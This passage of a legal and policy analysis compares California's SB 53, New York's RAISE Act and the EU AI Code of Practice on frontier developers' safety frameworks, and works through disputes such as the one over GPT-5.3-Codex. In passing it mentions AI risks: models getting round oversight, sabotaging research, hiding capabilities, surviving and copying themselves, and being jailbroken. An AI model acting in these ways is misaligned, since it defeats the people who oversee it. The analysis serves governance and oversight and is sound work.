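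| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | Encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls | Each measure |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | An internal plan for sorting, investigating and reporting incidents | Whether staff followed the plan |
| 9. Internal governance to make sure all this happens | Oversight by named boards and committees | Whether they received the material they were meant to see |
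| 10. Risk from internal use, including models that get round oversight | The process covers internal deployment "in some cases" | Little, because OpenAI doesn't specify the cases |

The statute requires little on some points. In the fifth row, for example, a developer only has to describe its approach to outside testing, so "we may ask for some help" is arguably enough.

The New York State Senate's text lists the same ten matters as California's, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, rather than how the developer approaches it. An approach can be an attitude or a general policy, while handling something in detail suggests a procedure, with people who carry it out and a point at which they do so. OpenAI's sentence on external experts might therefore meet California's requirement but not New York's, because it leaves out who the experts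 are, when OpenAI consults them and what it does with their advice.

The stricter wording doesn't require a developer to have a good procedure. A company would still have described how it handles the matter if it explained in great detail that one employee spends an afternoon looking over the test results. But detail makes a weak procedure easier to see and gives an investigator something to check.

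California has not yet settled how much detail it expects in a framework. Ziosi lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. New York has a clearer way to settle the question because its DFS office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and require developers to send it their frameworks. SB 53 does not expressly give any agency such powers over frameworks.

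### Commitment 1 of the Code

The Code's first commitment is also to write, implement and update a framework, but it requires more specific content than either state law. A signatory must state when in a model's life it will run lighter tests between full assessments. It must justify its risk tiers and the acceptance criteria that use them, outline the mitigations each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also explain who inside the company is responsible for which risks, and whether input from outsiders such as governments affects its decisions.

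Linking tiers to mitigations closes a gap in SB 53, which allows a framework to cover thresholds in one section and mitigations in another without connecting them. OpenAI comes close to this in its public document, where it describes the tiers at length and then promises "appropriate" measures. The AI Office's version may contain more, since OpenAI calls the published one a summary.

The two systems also differ in who can read the full framework. In California, the developer publishes the same text for everyone and may remove trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Under the Code, the public may see only a summary, but the signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework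 or an update to it.

The most useful part of Commitment 1 may be the yearly self-assessment. Both state laws require a developer to review its framework once a year and update it "as appropriate", but neither requires it to check whether it has followed the framework. A signatory of the Code must check this at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is failing. It must record any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them, and make a plan if there is a risk of more. An official who obtained this record would have the developer's own list of its breaches. METR (2025) has published a model framework for companies that want to follow the Code, with sections on what triggers such an assessment and what it includes.

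A developer has a reason to keep that list short, but writing "none" after a year in which staff knew of several items that belonged on it would be much more serious than missing a deadline.

### How much the published frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or described a systematic way of looking for unknown risks.

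The study also calculated that a company adopting the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 52%. The gap between 35% and 52% is probably the easiest part to close, because a developer can hardly dismiss a practice as impossible when a competitor has already committed to it. The remaining 48% would require measures that none of the twelve frameworks included.

These scores are better evidence of what companies promised voluntarily than of whether they comply with the law. SB 53 requires a framework to describe some approach to each of ten matters, so a framework scoring 8% could comply if it covered them all, and one scoring 35% could violate the law by leaving out internal use. The study also appeared just before SB 53 took effect and months before OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework.

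### How to show a breach

To prove that a developer broke its framework, someone has to find a commitment in it and establish what that commitment required in the case at hand and what the developer did. This is simple for the promise to give three biologists two weeks of access, because logs showing only four days would prove a breach.

Commitments can be hard to identify in a safety framework because much of a typical framework describes current practice, as in "Our staff receive regular security training". SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework, so the sensible reading is that describing a protocol also commits the developer to following it. Otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by describing its protocols without ever writing "we will".

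Most of the difficulty in checking whether a developer followed its framework is in establishing what the framework required. In an if-then commitment, the condition, the action and the deadline can each be uncertain. If a developer promises to apply "strong safeguards" before "wide deployment" of a "highly capable" model, reasonable people could disagree about what each of the three phrases means, and the developer can defend itself if its reading of any one of them is accepted.

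Some commitments are worded so that a developer can't breach them. If a framework says the developer "may" consult outside experts, the developer can follow it without consulting any. "As appropriate" is a little stronger, because a developer that did nothing would have trouble defending itself. But if it took some measures, a prosecutor would need to persuade a court that no reasonable company could have thought them appropriate, and both sides would bring expert witnesses.

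This gives developers an incentive to be vague. If two companies have identical safety practices, but one describes them precisely and the other writes only that it does what is appropriate, only the first can be caught falling short. A law that enforces promises without specifying how exact they must be could therefore make frameworks vaguer than they were when voluntary. The main legal limit on this is the duty to describe how the developer approaches each matter, because a framework that is vague enough describes nothing. That argument is much easier to win under New York's law, which requires the description to be "in detail".

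### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came in early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model with "High" cyber ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at this level removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out. The model had completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had completed 8.

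The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required at this level. The safeguards concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not yet have a separate compliance document, and in its reported defence it disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant, not whether it was binding.

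The commitment is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with columns for the ability that triggers a response, the risk it creates, and the safeguards. For High cyber ability, the safeguards column calls for protection "against misalignment" in the case of "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. But the risk column describes the danger of a model bypassing OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said that the safeguards were needed only for a model with both abilities, and that this model lacked long-range autonomy.

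The Midas Project's reading fits the words better. The safeguards column states conditions explicitly, such as limiting another safeguard to external deployment, so OpenAI could have added one about autonomy. But OpenAI's reading makes sense of the table as a whole. The column is headed "risk-specific", and the only misalignment risk in that row involves autonomy, so without autonomy the safeguard would have no risk to address.

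A second table in the framework leaves the question open. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High ability in any of the main categories. Read literally, this covers GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI was treating as High in biology as well. But because the entry is about autonomy, OpenAI could argue it applies only to autonomous models.

In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and accepted that readers could take it to mean that High cyber ability was enough. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

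Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, someone still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that models complete by typing commands to a computer, and on the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

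The evidence in the system card is mixed, and without a threshold it doesn't show whether the condition was met. OpenAI's testers wrote that the model's results in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw it still making new findings after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks, and that in other tests it often gave up or asked for hints.

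OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cyber ability because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because there was no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber ability, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the framework.

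OpenAI's conduct is the least disputed part. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI had come close to admitting that it did not have them. The dispute therefore depended almost entirely on what one table meant.

The law gives no clear rule for reading such a table. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project. OpenAI would benefit from the rule courts often apply to unclear penal laws, which favours the party facing punishment, but a framework is neither a contract nor a penal law. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework on those grounds, so a developer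 that honestly misreads its own framework might still violate the law.

No official finding on the allegation is public. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but its first page names the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

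### Later disputes over OpenAI's frameworks

The July break-in led to another argument about the Preparedness Framework. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. This commitment is fairly clear, and the dispute is about whether the models reached the Critical level. In September, OpenAI placed a new model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level.

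That same month the Midas Project alleged at least three further violations, this time based on the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra, although it had set out a tier system in May. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

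OpenAI's framework is weaker than the commitment Forlini describes, which is to give each new model a tier in all four risk categories. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and it has no tiers for one of the categories, harmful manipulation. It also wrote that it would publish "details" of its assessments at launch, but did not say these would include the tiers.

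The allegation is strongest on loss of control, for which OpenAI did write three tiers. Its framework says that staff review the tiers in every category before accepting a risk. An investigator could ask for the record of that review for Astra, and either it exists or it doesn't. The public can't tell, because an unpublished tier and a tier that nobody assigned look the same from outside. (SB 53 separately requires a summary of the results in the transparency report, which may give the Midas Project a better argument than the framework does.)

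### How a developer can lawfully weaken its framework

A developer can change a commitment it finds inconvenient. Under both state laws, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of any material modification. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the new version doesn't have to be as protective as the old one. The statutes also don't require the justification to be a good one, so saying that competitors don't do the same would satisfy the requirement.

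The 30 days allowed for publishing a change can leave the public framework out of date. Suppose a developer removes a safeguard from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without that safeguard on 5 March, and publishes the change on 31 March. For almost four weeks, anyone comparing the model with the public framework would see a violation, while the developer would answer that it was complying with the new version. The published text is probably binding until the developer publishes a replacement, because SB 53 requires developers to comply with and publish the same framework, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

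OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 shows how much a developer can change its framework while publishing the change and the reasons for it. The earlier version listed Model Autonomy among the risks that OpenAI tracked most closely. The new version kept one part of that category, AI self-improvement, in the same group. It moved long-range autonomy and a model's ability to survive and copy itself to a lower group of "research categories", for which OpenAI sets no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI explained that it did not yet understand well enough how these abilities could lead to severe harm.

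That explanation may well have been right. SB 53 was not yet in force, but publishing the new text with its reasons would have satisfied the statute. Ten months later, OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the ability it had moved down, and the company still had no threshold for that ability.

The revision also made some requirements stricter, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented it mainly as a tightening. The same announcement introduced a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards without rewriting the framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after confirming that the situation has changed and saying so publicly. A developer that uses such a clause is still following its framework, so the state rules on modifications might never apply.

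Under the Code, a signatory that changes its framework must add a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The AI Office sees the new text within days. The framework must also remain "state-of-the-art", so explaining a change isn't enough. Neither state law has this standard. The AI Office would have a good reason to object if one company dropped a safeguard that its competitors kept, but it would find it harder to object if they all dropped it in the same year.

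## Whether any of the laws sets a limit the developer did not choose

Suppose a developer's framework promises to withhold a model only if the company's own staff put the yearly chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The staff estimate 8%, and the developer publishes a summary of their work and releases the model. The release complies with the framework, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act would allow it. It could still break EU law, but the AI Office would have to argue that 8% is too high, and neither the AI Act nor the Code gives a figure for acceptable risk.

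### The EU duty to mitigate

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The duty doesn't depend on the developer's framework, so a company can't satisfy it just by writing a weak framework and obeying it. For a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, the AI Office has to apply the article's brief wording more or less directly.

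The Act doesn't specify how far developers must reduce the risk. Mitigating a risk means lessening it, so on the most literal reading a developer could fulfil the duty by cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 8% to 7%. The duty would then require almost nothing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is based on a stricter reading. Its commitments on accepting risk and on safeguards both cite Article 55(1) as their legal basis, and both aim for risk that is "acceptable", not merely lower. The Commission presumably shares this reading, since it found the Code adequate for showing compliance, but the EU's courts would make the final decision.

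Signing the Code doesn't replace the duty either. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could therefore accept that a signatory had followed every measure and still find that it had not mitigated a risk enough. It would more likely argue that the signatory had misapplied the Code, since many of the Code's terms are open to interpretation. Either way, the Office can now order a developer to reduce a risk.

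### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, a signatory sets tiers for each systemic risk to mark how dangerous a model has become. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, though the signatory may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

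That last rule requires a developer to keep at least one tier above any its models have reached. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. If the model has also reached the top cyber tier in the company's compliance framework, OpenAI needs to write a higher one.

A signatory to the Code may use something other than tiers for a risk that tiers don't suit, but not for the four specified risks. Harmful manipulation is one of those four, and OpenAI has published no tiers for it. This seems to conflict with the Code, unless the version of OpenAI's framework that the AI Office has includes some.

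The signatory must also justify why its use of the tiers ensures that both each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The overall risk can be much larger than any single risk. If a developer accepted four independent risks that each had a 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 1 − 0.991^4, or about 3.6%. A developer that would accept at most 1% for any single risk would still have to explain why 3.6% in total was acceptable.

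Signatories apply these criteria with a safety margin, because a test result may understate the danger. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the test, that the testers did not find everything it can do, and that users get around its safeguards.

A signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going ahead, for example by withholding the model, restricting who may use it, or recalling it. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, starting with the list of risks. The Code has no exception for a developer whose competitors have already released something just as dangerous. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in that situation, as its own policy allows, it would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable.

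Commitment 5 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks, and to suit the way the developer releases the model. For example, training a model to refuse questions about pathogens may work well enough in a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, but it may be inadequate if anyone can download the weights, because someone can retrain the model to stop refusing.

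### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know how much its model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It recruits 200 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. Under the developer's framework, the model enters a higher tier if it raises the share of people who succeed by 20 percentage points. The developer promises not to release a model in that tier without much stronger safeguards.

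In the trial, 12 of the 100 people without the model succeed, compared with 24 of the 100 people with it. The difference of 12 points is well below the tier. But with only 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100), or about 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 22.5 points, so the true effect could be above the tier.

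For the same model, tier and data, the result now depends on the safety margin. With a margin of 5 points, the developer has to act once the measured difference reaches 15, so the model passes. A margin that covered the sampling error would be about 10.5 points, so the developer would have to act at 9.5 and the model would fail.

The developer could also run a bigger trial. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the sampling error would shrink to about 5.3 points, and the model would pass even with a margin that covered that error. Tying the margin to sampling error gives developers a reason to measure more carefully. The margin would still need to be larger than the sampling error to allow for weak testing, later improvements and failed safeguards.

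| Part of the decision | What the developer chooses | What the Code fixes |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | The laboratory task and the success rate | Tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do |
| The tier | 20 points | At least one tier must be out of the model's reach, and the developer must justify its tiers |
| The margin | 5 points, 10.5 points or some other figure | There must be a margin, and it must allow for several kinds of error |
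| The verdict | How to weigh the evidence | The developer must find the risk acceptable before going ahead |
| What follows a failure | Which safeguards to add | The developer must reassess the model, and the safeguards must withstand attack |

The developer chose the most important number, the 20 points, itself. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could reject a tier set at 80 points as unsuitable, because a model would reach it only by turning nearly every novice into a competent virologist. The Office would have a much harder time objecting to 25.

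The glossary doesn't define "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable, which is circular. The Code gives the AI Office a way to reject criteria that are plainly too lax, but the developer chooses among those that experts could defend.

The Code is more definite about protecting models from theft. A signatory chooses which attackers its security should withstand, but the choice must include insiders and a certain kind of outside group. The glossary describes the outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company at the start. A developer that planned only for lone hackers would fall short of the Code no matter what its framework promised. (The security commitment exempts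 a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.)

### The "state of the art"

The Code also limits the developer's choice by measuring its work against other people's. A signatory's framework, tests and methods for modelling and estimating risk must all be at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond "best practice". Best practice is whatever developers of such models accept as best, so a developer can't defend an outdated test by showing that its competitors use it too.

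This helps if several companies drop a safeguard in the same year. They could change what counts as best practice, but the published research would remain. The protection is weaker for safeguards than for tests, because safeguards only have to be "appropriate", and best practice can be enough for that. According to a recital, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means.

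The state of the art may be inadequate. Suppose the best known filter for dangerous questions still lets through one attempt in fifty, and a determined user can make thousands of attempts. A developer that installs the filter has done as well as anyone could, but the model may still be too dangerous to release. Commitment 4 matters most in that situation because it doesn't let a developer go ahead just because it has done its best.

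### No such limit in California or New York

Neither state law has an equivalent of Commitment 4. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the rewritten RAISE Act, lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Releasing a model that is too dangerous is not itself a ground for a penalty. Both laws require the framework to cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but neither limits what the developer may decide.

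Both laws mention "due care" in their findings, which give the legislature's reasons for acting and don't impose duties. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and New York copied the sentence. A court might use that sentence to interpret an ambiguous duty elsewhere in the law, but neither law has a duty about the level of risk.

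New York's DFS office could not easily add a limit by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the department's rulemaking power broad. But that power is for implementing the act, and the only additions the act mentions are further reporting and publication requirements. If the office set a maximum level of risk, developers would have a good argument that it had exceeded its authority.

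Ordinary negligence law sets a limit the developer did not choose, and it still applies because the RAISE Act leaves duties under other laws in place. People harmed by a dangerous model could sue the developer for releasing it carelessly, even if the developer had fully followed its framework. But courts mostly apply negligence law after the harm, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what the company could pay.

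### The limits that both states dropped

The California and New York legislatures have both passed bills that set a limit the developer did not choose. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties. Its other contentious parts included new liability for developers, a "full shutdown" capability for models, and a duty on cloud companies to monitor customers' AI development (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

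Courts don't let an industry define reasonable care for itself. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court found that this was no excuse, since a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Under SB 1047, a court could have applied the same reasoning to a developer whose framework was no worse than other developers'.

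The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature first passed, went further by prohibiting large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." It also required them to put in place appropriate safeguards against that risk. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons or from certain crimes by a largely unsupervised model. Deploying included a developer's own use of the model, except for training, development and testing.

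Unlike a duty of care, which concerns a developer's conduct, New York's ban depended on how dangerous the release was. A developer could have tested a model carefully, concluded in good faith that it was safe, and still violated the ban if the risk was in fact unreasonable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) put the ban under the heading "Strict Liability", which usually means liability without fault. That label fits the case of a developer who made an honest mistake, but a court would still have had to decide which risks were reasonable.

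That decision would have been difficult. In US negligence law, a common rule of thumb is that it is unreasonable to leave out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a catastrophe costing $20 billion, the answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $20 million a year and the developer should pay for the safeguard. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $2 million and the developer doesn't have to. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so each side would have found an expert to support its figure.

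Hochul raised a similar objection when she signed the bill in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that she had agreed changes with the legislature. The rewritten act repealed both the ban on unreasonably dangerous models and the duty to have appropriate safeguards. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which was 19 March 2026 by the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul signed the replacement eight days later, so the ban may have been in force, on paper, for about a week.

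The rewrite broadened the act in one respect. Under the original text, harm inflicted by another person counted only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities were a "substantial factor" in it. The rewrite removed both conditions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's definition of the danger is now easier to meet, but a developer has fewer duties once a model meets it.

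According to CSIS, the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the shift to transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047. These accounts explain why the limits disappeared, but they don't show whether the limits would have worked, since no court ever applied one.

### New York's bill for minimum standards

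In May 2026, Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill to restore some of this. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would give the DFS office until 1 July 2028 to adopt minimum standards for large frontier developers' frameworks, in order "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult developers, academics, civil society and the attorney general, and review the standards every year.

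The bill would regulate frameworks rather than models directly, but because the RAISE Act already requires a developer to comply with its framework, a minimum standard for the document would also be a minimum standard for the developer's conduct. For example, if the office required every framework to rule out releasing models above a certain tier, a developer that released one would violate the act. The office could also require much less, such as that every framework include a tier for cyberattacks, and let the developer decide where that tier begins.

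The bill requires the office to consider laws in other jurisdictions, so the office could borrow from the EU's Code, most obviously its safety margin and its rule against going ahead with unacceptable risk. The bill's official status page, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), showed it in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee in June 2026. The two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so a sponsor will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass by then.

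### Do the duties come down to disclosure?

If a developer sets its own limit and can lower it without anyone's approval, the state laws may only require it to tell the public what it has decided. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes roughly this argument. It contends that under SB 53 a big AI company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. SB 53 also would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use.

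The group slightly overstates its case, because a developer whose framework promises to fix a newly discovered danger within a week has a duty to act within that week. The state laws therefore require a developer to disclose its own limits and follow the current version of them. Better checking wouldn't change that requirement. Illinois now requires annual outside audits, but the auditors confirm that companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with a very poor framework could therefore still receive a clean report.

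One reply is that companies behave differently once a public promise binds them, which seems right for everyday decisions. A safety team that wants two more weeks of testing can now tell its managers that skipping the tests would be illegal, and rewriting the framework to save two weeks would be embarrassing. Companies also usually write their limits before they know which model will reach them, when it is easier to be strict.

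The reply is much weaker when a lot of money is at stake. If holding back a model would cost a developer $500 million and let a rival get ahead, a few days of bad press would do little to deter the developer from revising its framework. The risk is also likely to be greatest in these cases, because the most capable models tend to be both the most valuable and the most dangerous.

Another reply is that publication lets people compare companies, and no company wants to look the worst. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* acknowledges that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. It suggests the bigger change may be cultural, as buyers and investors come to expect risk assessments and transparency reports.

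Customers probably care more about risks to themselves than about catastrophic risks, though. A bank choosing a chatbot will want to know whether it leaks account details. The bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to a stranger trying to make a pathogen, because it wouldn't bear most of the harm. Investors and insurers have more reason to care, since a catastrophe could ruin the developer. Before SB 53, anyone could compare the published frameworks, yet even the best scored poorly. Comparison can also push standards down, as OpenAI's clause about competitors' safeguards shows.

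The third reply is that fixed rules can't keep pace with AI, which is why John Bailey, who wrote the AEI report on the state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Ziosi describes a related dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. On this view, the main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence that later laws can use.

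The risk of going out of date is a good argument against writing a number or a particular test into a statute. If a legislature had banned models above a certain score on a 2024 hacking test, nearly every new model would now break the rule. It is a poor argument against "reasonable care" or the "state of the art", because what those phrases require changes as people learn more. The usual complaint about such phrases, which Hochul made, is that they aren't specific enough. If lawmakers reject every specific limit because it will go out of date and every general one because it is vague, they have ruled out all limits.

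A regulator that writes specific standards and revises them often would avoid most of both problems. New York's new bill proposes roughly this. The regulator would need staff who understand the models as well as the developers do, and it might still get the standards wrong. Bailey could fairly answer that a bad binding standard is worse than none if it makes companies spend their time on the wrong danger.

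These commentators disagree less than they first seem to. Bailey calls transparency a starting point, Ziosi writes that SB 53 "should not be the final chapter", and Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it a good first step for a state. The group mainly objects to copying it into federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could add a limit in its next session, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree it needs changing. If Congress adopted SB 53's approach and overrode the state laws, developers might go on setting their own limits for a long time.

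## What developers must report about each model, and to whom

If developers choose their own limits, other people need to see how each new model compares with those limits. In September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, is open only to vetted people and organisations. A release like this triggers separate reporting duties in California and the EU, and from January 2027 it will also trigger New York's, with the public receiving the smallest share of the evidence.

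### The public transparency report

Under both state laws, a developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the report must contain seven basic facts, such as the release date and the supported languages. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. New York's list is the same.

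A summary can be very short. Suppose a developer publishes the seven facts and then writes one sentence on each required topic: "We assessed the model for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. We found every risk acceptable. One outside company ran some of the tests. We applied the safeguards in our framework." A court might decide that this has too little detail to count as a summary, but neither law expressly requires test scores, a description of the tests or a reason for releasing the model.

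The duty to publish a transparency report depends on deployment, which means letting anyone outside the company use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Mythos 5.1 counts as deployed, even though few people can use it. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. If only the developer's own staff use a model, the developer does not have to publish a report, however long they use it.

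Each developer largely decides for itself when a model is "substantially modified", because its framework has to describe how it makes that decision. On 29 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on it. An agent that works all day can do things that a chatbot that only responds to questions can't, even though both may run on exactly the same model.

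Developers can use a system card, the long document in which they describe a model's tests and safeguards, as their transparency report if it contains the required items. The big companies published such cards before SB 53, but not reliably. Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' limitations and risk assessments, but later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the documents were "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published one. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre. Fortune found that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

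SB 53 would deal with two of these three problems, but it does much less about the third, meagre cards. A developer now breaks the law if it releases a frontier model before publishing its card, and training compute determines which models are frontier models, whatever the developer calls them.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that developers often reported little about their evaluations. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism, and even those tests seemed to lack validity. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but its reporting duty wouldn't necessarily have raised the figure. It requires a developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, so a developer whose assessments consisted of a meeting could comply by summarising that meeting.

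### One system card against the list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The table compares it with the eleven items in SB 53.

| Item in SB 53 | What the card contains | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | anthropic.com, on the cover | Yes |
| A way to contact the developer | A link to Anthropic's support page | Yes |
| Release date | 1 September 2026, on the cover | Yes, if the model came out that day |
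| Supported languages | A statement that Claude is "multilingual" and that quality varies by language | Arguable, because this describes the languages without naming them |
| Types of output | Text only | Yes |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; sensitive work by vetted users for Mythos | Yes, in broad terms |
| Restrictions on use | A link to the usage policy, and the kinds of task that Fable's safeguards block | Yes |
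| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Chapters on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment | Yes |
| Results | A judgement on each risk, with test results | Yes |
| Third-party involvement | Most tests were in-house; METR and other outside testers also took part | Yes |
| Other steps under the framework | Biological safeguards carried over from Fable 5, cautious cyber filters, monitoring of internal use | Yes |

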